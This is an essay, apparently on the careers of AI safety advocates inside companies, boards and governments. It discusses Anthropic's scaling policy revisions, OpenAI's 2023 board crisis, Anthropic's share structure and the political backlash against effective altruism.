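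How much a new hire adds to the AI industry depends mostly on the shortage of talent. Suppose an AI company hires an engineer from a firm that makes hospital software, and the runner-up is 90% as good. If the company has a single vacancy and the runner-up stays out of AI, the industry gains only a tenth of an engineer. If the runner-up gets the next vacancy or a job at a rival, the industry gains almost a whole engineer. Companies that hire as fast as they can are closer to the second case.

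The replaceability defence is also weaker than people want it to be. If someone else would have done a safety job nearly as well, taking that job does less good too. In the earlier formula *pV*(2*q* − 1), being replaceable reduces *V* but doesn't change *q*, so it makes a harmful job less harmful but never beneficial.

A better version of the argument for taking such a job is that the runner-up would care less about safety. An employee who does the same harm as her replacement would have done, but also some good, leaves the world better off. Opponents answer that this requires her to be no better than the runner-up at making AI more capable, to be noticeably better at making it safer, and to have nothing more useful to do outside the company. Few product engineers meet these conditions. The argument works better for a manager who helps decide which models to release, because her judgement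 could matter more than her output.

### The spread and revision of company safety policies

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the best-known case of people inside one company changing what others do. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to help make biological weapons, and it had to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice calls for them.

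Anthropic (2026) counted this spread among the policy's successes when it announced the third version, and 80,000 Hours also thinks the policy influenced the other two companies. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce frameworks. Without Anthropic's example, rivals would probably have published something, perhaps later and with less detail.

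The policy's effect is easier to see inside Anthropic, where it made certain safeguards a condition of launching a model and so gave the people building them a deadline. They developed filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic switched on the full set of safeguards for its most capable models in May 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update so far. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of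 nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

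Anthropic lists four more versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's non-binding goals have had some effect. One was for the company to find as many ways around its own weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But meeting it didn't require Anthropic to hold back a profitable model, as a pause would have.

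Competition explains the direction of these changes well. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing, but dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition explains less well why Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when AI companies were already racing. The beliefs of the people in charge probably mattered more to that decision. New laws haven't replaced the promise. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the company decide most of the contents.

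Staff influence also doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky argued for the 2026 change. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, and he thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. He is one of the clearest examples of the indirect route. He helped found a main funder of work on AI risk, studied the problem for years, then joined Anthropic and helped change its central safety policy. People who share his aims disagree about whether he made the policy better or worse, which is the sign uncertainty that worried Muehlhauser.

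If competition is the main constraint, persuading one employer achieves little, and employees have more reason to organise across companies. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its competitors. The statement had some support from management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). But it required little of the companies, because it doesn't commit any of them to slow down.

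Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter about military AI in 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signers accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. The letter was meant to let workers at each company know where the others stood.

### Money, silence and resignation

An employee who disagrees with her company may find it expensive to leave. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. AI companies usually pay partly in equity, which employees receive over several years and partly lose if they leave early. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee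 with a hundred-thousandth of the company would own $20 million of stock, and she would lose $1 million if a delayed model cut the share price by 5%. That could affect how she reads an ambiguous safety test, even if she isn't greedy.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used equity to keep former employees quiet. People who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, refused to sign when he left that spring, believing that refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements in the past, but it has stopped and no longer enforces the old ones.

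Anthropic now has a policy that protects staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its responsible scaling policy. This is an improvement, but the 2026 revision of the scaling policy has fewer rules, so there are fewer kinds of breach for staff to report.

The best-known departures were from OpenAI in the spring of 2024. A year earlier, the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team reportedly never got the promised share. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May, as did several colleagues, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

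Miles Brundage, whose 2017 guide advised people to aim for high posts in governments and AI companies, followed his own advice and became OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI. He left in October 2024, having concluded that he would be more independent and freer to publish outside the company. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble".

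OpenAI lost more safety staff in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety with research (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Robinson resigned in October and criticized OpenAI's method of trial and error, saying it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

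The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety. Earlier reports said that OpenAI suspected them of mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired them for that or for dissent, and other employees may keep quiet in case it was dissent.

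Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached the largest audience. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention and says that company chiefs added to it by calling for a slowdown. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. A lot had happened since Coxon left, so his resignation may not have prompted these changes.

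Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. So at least some of Anthropic's staff could speak bluntly in September 2026 without resigning first.

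Coxon's case is awkward for both sides. People listened partly because he had spent three years helping to train these models, which is the work that opponents tell people to refuse. But nobody can plan a career around reaching 100 million people. Opponents add that a whistleblower usually gets one chance and has to recognise the right moment, and that there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces outsiders. Companies also tend to show their most sensitive results only to senior staff, so a recent recruit might not see the evidence in time.

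Experience at an AI company can also rule out later jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee, especially one who still owns equity. In the US government, conflict-of-interest law would bar her from decisions that affect her old company until she sold her shares, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. Some governments will hire from the companies anyway, as the examples of Irving and Leung show. Someone who hopes to become a regulator should find out before she joins how she could sell her equity and what she would have to sign when she leaves.

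### Should anyone join?

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked for almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* lays out the case against his decision. He put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He believed no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try.

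He joined because he thought he was well suited to the work and that it might matter a lot. He conceded that most of the danger probably comes from AI that disobeys such a document, which better wording might not prevent. But a model could also do terrible things while following badly chosen instructions, and he expected the contents to matter in ways nobody had foreseen. He also wanted to see up close how companies develop AI, after years of writing about it.

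He responded to the acceleration argument that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He didn't think his decision depended on it, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. He was more concerned that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, which makes them more likely to think alike and less willing to criticise the company. He accepted that he was adding to that problem.

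Carlsmith also took precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely about AI, and he said losing that freedom would be a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford both to quit and to see Anthropic's shares fall. He was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost, and three months later the company gave up its commitment to pause.

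One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's essay read like a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he should be campaigning for an international treaty. People who oppose joining AI companies more generally say that the companies' safety work mostly makes it easier for them to continue developing AI, and that employees have already tried to change the companies' direction from the inside and failed because of commercial incentives. They recommend working at policy groups, government institutes and independent research organisations instead.

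The 2024 departures and the 2026 revision support the opponents' view that employees can rarely make a company accept a large commercial loss. Carlsmith's job didn't require that. Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026 and credited him with writing significant parts of it, so within about two months he was shaping how a leading company trains its models. The opponents' flat "no" was advice to software engineers, and it is probably right for them, since most would speed up development and could do useful work elsewhere. It is much less convincing for the few people a company will pay to do safety work they couldn't do anywhere else.

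## Boards, trusts and founding a company

A company's board can make the company accept a large loss, which employees can rarely do. Directors can dismiss the chief executive or tell her not to release a model they think is too dangerous. An adviser has to persuade someone with that authority, and has influence only while that person listens. A board seat at a frontier AI company therefore looks like one of the best posts the indirect route could lead to.

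But a board's decision holds only if other people go along with it. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from the managers they supervise. If they dismiss the chief executive, they need staff who will work for her successor, investors who will keep funding the company, and an explanation the public believes. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but they had almost none of this support.

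### A $30 million board seat

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from what OpenAI did with the money. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and to build relationships with leading AI researchers. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI.

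OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion before Open Philanthropy made its grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement from a funder known for caring about safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* agreed that OpenAI didn't depend on the money, and recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in. If so, the grant did little to bring OpenAI into existence, which answers one criticism of the grant, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage.

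The seat itself gave Karnofsky more influence. After Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four directors OpenAI listed, along with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The same discussion credits Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but says it is hard to show what any one director changed. During his time on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft, the investor that later did most to defeat the board.

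Karnofsky left in 2021, after the Amodeis had gone to start a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at the think tank CSET, joined that September. Three other directors left in 2023, and the rest couldn't agree on replacements. That left six directors, so four votes were now enough to remove Altman. The six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur with ties to effective altruism.

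### The removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, supplied much of the case against Altman. He testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner's relations with Altman were already bad. In October 2023 she had co-written a CSET paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman reportedly tried to remove her from the board because of it.

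On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, only minutes before the announcement. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and running the combined company, but he declined. On Sunday they named their second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares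 at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They had acted hastily and had not expected to destabilise the company.

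That May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told members he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety processes.

Her account doesn't contradict the law firm's finding, because the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model. But a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive misinforms it about safety, so the loss of trust would have been a safety problem even if no product was dangerous yet.

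### Why the board lost

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power over the board. The company had told them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. The staff had no vote either, yet they decided the outcome. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant that nearly all of them could leave at once, which gave them power, as Hirschman's theory of exit and voice predicts.

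The directors' last resort was to let the company collapse. Toner reportedly told executives that even this could be consistent with the mission. But the staff would have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them. From the directors' point of view, that would probably have been worse than having Altman back.

Some observers blame how the board carried out the firing. The directors had no permanent successor ready and had not secured Microsoft's support. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence in the memo, soon backed Altman's return. If the board had published three or four clear examples of its concerns on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it would still have been asking them to risk a great deal of money.

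In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object to a structure in which a company raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets people who answer to nobody decide how much profit to give up. The usual criticism of such "guardians" is that they will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission.

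Their precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to independent directors who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. At OpenAI, similarly, the directors lost their seats, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left.

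This is a good warning, but the evidence for it is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades without a public breakdown, and some of OpenAI's safety researchers might have left anyway.

The directors' defenders say the board had to try to remove Altman. If the directors believed he was misleading them, keeping quiet would have let them stay on the board but left them without useful influence, another example of Thomson's effectiveness trap. Toner and McCauley stood by the decision in The Economist in May 2024, where they also concluded that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and called for government regulation.

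The directors probably had good reason to act, but the structure made success unlikely, and their secrecy made it even less likely. Anyone who accepts a similar seat will probably have the least authority when the company is doing well, because staff and investors then have the most to lose.

OpenAI has since given its overseers more formal power. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

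Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

### Starting a company instead

Founders choose the first staff and investors and write the rules, so they don't have to win over an existing institution. Seven people who had worked at OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Founding a company this way is the most ambitious form of the indirect route, since they used skills, reputations and contacts built at one AI company to create another. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's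 first investment round, which raised $124 million.

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a 2023 statement of its views on safety. It expected very powerful AI to arrive soon whether or not Anthropic took part. Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, which most outside researchers cannot afford to build, so people who want to study those dangers need a frontier company of their own. Anthropic also hoped to get governments to listen to it and to draw its rivals into what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top" on safety.

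Critics reply that people worried about AI risk helped to start the race, and have repeatedly used this argument to join it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, considered AI a leading threat to human survival, and Tallinn was an early investor there too. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, partly because they didn't trust Google, which owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they didn't trust its leaders. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

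In each case the founders may have been right that someone else would build the technology. But each new company brought more money and talent into the field, and gave the others a reason to hurry.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its founders were already building large models at OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have had a longer lead and less competition on safety. Anthropic also says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the best public models had nearly caught up.

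That restraint was easier when Anthropic was a small company with few customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that it won't slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build later models. Its founders wanted a careful company at the frontier, but it now has to race its rivals to stay there.

In the earlier formula, *pV*(2*q* − 1), *V* is far higher for founding a leading AI company than for a fellowship or a research job. So *q*, the chance that the influence helps, matters more here than anywhere else on the indirect route. If the founders are wrong, they may have added a competitor to a very dangerous race, while a fellow who is wrong about AI policy may only have spoiled a clause in a bill.

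### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage for a goal rather than for particular people. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, a share that would rise to a majority over time. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

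The first five trustees included Christiano and Jason Matheny, two of the best-known people to have taken the indirect route. Both soon left, Matheny in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at RAND and Christiano in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. A person with enough standing to be a good trustee is often wanted elsewhere, and may not be able to do both jobs.

By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

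Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added a second centre of power, a single share owned by a company that belongs to the seven founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that this was meant to protect them from shareholder pressure, and that they had never had extra votes before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the main rules:

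| Who | What they decide | How this can change |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, four of seven | No expiry date, but others can overrule it |
| The founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% of other shareholder votes, including elections for the remaining directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in it for 90 days |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9% | Their votes decide if most founders can't agree |
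| Employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters | |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Shares usually gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they hold about a tenth of the company. If they each give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

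The trust's share has no expiry date, but its position is less secure than that suggests. Its original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter, writing before the filing, called this a "kill switch" and thought it might explain why Anthropic had avoided OpenAI's fate. In early October, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

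If the founders' share lapses, the trust will be the most powerful body left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly. The prospectus also provides for the trust's share to pass to someone else. If that happened, directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

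### How a conflict like OpenAI's would go at Anthropic

If investors wanted Anthropic to release a profitable model and the founders wanted to hold it back, the company's structure would protect the founders well. Public shareholders can't outvote them or remove the trust's directors. Anthropic also has about $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could survive for some time without new investment. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Amazon and Google have influence as suppliers even without votes.

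Suppose the trust's directors think Dario Amodei has misled them about a dangerous model and want to dismiss him. If the trust has filled all four of its seats, those directors have a majority of one, so they could lose the vote if just one of them changed their mind, as Sutskever did. In early October, one of the four seats had been empty since May, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

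Even if the trust's directors won the vote, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board did. The other founders might leave with Amodei, and much of the staff might follow. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees wouldn't have to threaten to leave, because they could overrule the trust by voting. OpenAI's staff had no formal power when they defeated its board.

The founders might also disagree, as OpenAI's did. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast their special vote, but if no four agree, the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A deadlock over safety could therefore give investors the deciding vote on general resolutions and on the directors the trust doesn't choose, though not on the board majority the trust appoints.

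None of these votes determines who decides whether to release a particular model. Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The trust gets advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither was an AI specialist, so both would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

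A director or trustee can prepare for such a conflict in ways that OpenAI's board didn't. She can meet safety researchers without their managers present, hire outside experts to check what the company tells her, and agree with her colleagues on a possible successor before anyone needs one. She can also keep a dated record of misleading statements, in a form she could publish without revealing secrets. Her colleagues may take this as disloyalty, and she would lose some of the trust that got her the seat.

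## How others react to a group that seeks influence

Colleagues may grow suspicious of someone on the indirect route, and a movement whose members take posts on boards, in Senate offices and at AI companies can also alarm people outside it. This can happen even if each member does an ordinary job well and breaks no rules.

### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, who in 2019 urged new graduates to build career capital outside effective altruism, discussed this problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, and recruiting students.

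He thought this community sought more power than most advocacy groups do, though he didn't accuse anyone of selfishness and accepted that nobody gets anything done without some power. The community's members judge actions by their consequences, and power is an obvious way to bring consequences about. They also believe the rest of the world will act too late, and they focus on elites.

Ngo then argued that people resist attempts to gain power, whatever the motive. Someone who wants a Senate job to prevent a catastrophe behaves much like someone who wants it for personal gain, and both will give good reasons. Outsiders can't check those reasons, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo saw this resistance in the criticism of billionaire philanthropy, in conspiracy-minded journalism about AI safety, and in the growth of accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible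 and defends open-source models.

Finally, he argued that the gamble gets bigger as AI becomes more important. People who took AI seriously early could end up with far more power than they have now. But control over AI will also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles, and most AI safety researchers are not.

In the discussion that followed, Ngo added that one skilful person can often gain influence without provoking anyone, but a whole movement can't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person in an influential post has one unit of influence, less half a percent of a unit for every member of her network, because suspicion of the network falls on all of them. With 100 people, each has half a unit and the total is 50. With 150, each has a quarter of a unit and the total is 37.5. The 150th person still gains a quarter of a unit, but she reduces the others'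 combined influence by about three quarters of a unit. Real networks may be less fragile, since allies also help each other, but a career adviser who looks at one applicant at a time would not notice the problem.

Ngo suggested two remedies. The first was to pursue legitimacy by informing the public and building safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. The second was to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI risk and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will take the danger seriously as it becomes clearer. A fellowship that followed the second suggestion would prefer a very able applicant who doubts the risk to a weaker one who shares the concern.

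He later added that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. When that backfires, they become more worried and seek more control. He thought this might be the most important lesson.

### Would a more cooperative movement do better?

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he disclosed this in it after a reader asked him to. Critics replied that his employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to restrain companies like his. Ngo answered that everyone already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. His job doesn't refute his argument, but the critics had a point about the remedy, because AI companies gain if safety advocates seek less power and the companies don't.

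Critics also doubted that the community seeks more power than other movements, and mentioned the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society, a British socialist group that spent decades getting its ideas into government. Ngo gave reasons to expect a difference but had no measurements of it.

Competence may not be enough either. An able official who thinks the risk is small could carry out a dangerous policy efficiently. One critic argued that lowering the risk would require people with a rare combination of views and abilities to hold power themselves. Ngo thought that people who expect a catastrophe tend to overrate plans that put their own side in charge. The critic still wanted limits on how a group could use its power, set while the group was gaining it. Otherwise its members would be asking everyone to trust them with power they didn't yet know how to use. Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility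 first and use it once the right policies are clearer requires that kind of trust.

Ngo (2025) argued in a talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, that a start-up can aim for the biggest possible effect because the worst outcome is usually bankruptcy, whereas people who shape national policy can do enormous harm. His example was environmentalism, which he blamed for climate change because it had blocked nuclear power. He told his audience to discount his more provocative claims by about a fifth, and the claim about environmentalism probably needs a larger discount. But he shared Muehlhauser's worry that influence may hurt as easily as it helps.

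The most pessimistic reply came from a reader who later reviewed the 2024 essay and scored it zero. The reader accepted Ngo's facts but thought that AI laws need public attention, and that American politics polarises any issue once voters care about it, whatever its advocates do. If that is right, a movement that followed Ngo's advice would give up influence and still be attacked.

Before the 2024 election, Ngo argued that safety advocates had given the accelerationists an enemy by criticising open-source AI, and that this might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to regulation. The Trump White House did strongly oppose regulation, but the criticism was probably less of a cause than he suggested. The accelerationists would have fought any rule that slowed AI down, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI as part of a general attack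 on his record.

### From newspaper stories to a White House memo

The attacks started in the press in the autumn of 2023, when Politico reported on effective altruists' influence over British AI policy and then on the fellows in Washington. The stories led to awkward questions, but those in power in both countries were mostly sympathetic.

That changed in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. In October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it was frightening people into passing rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism during a dispute with Anthropic over a military contract.

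The main campaign against effective altruism came in September 2026. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), it started after several leading figures in AI called for slower development. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration also cast effective altruists as the enemy in its online memes.

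A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was going around the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband's former philanthropy as parts of "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered veganism, abortion and the rights of digital minds.

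The order of events only partly supports Ngo. An open demand to slow AI down set off the September campaign. The administration opposed that demand because it feared losing to China and, as Forlini reports, hurting the stock market. Officials would have fought it even if no effective altruist had ever worked in Washington, but the network of jobs, grants and marriages gave them something easier to attack than the argument about risk.

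Some critics on the left made nearly the opposite complaint. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, shared Trump's dislike of the movement but thought its excesses went far beyond AI doom. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified their wealth and power. One side accuses effective altruists of crippling the technology industry and the other accuses them of serving its billionaires, but both see a small, rich group with too much influence.

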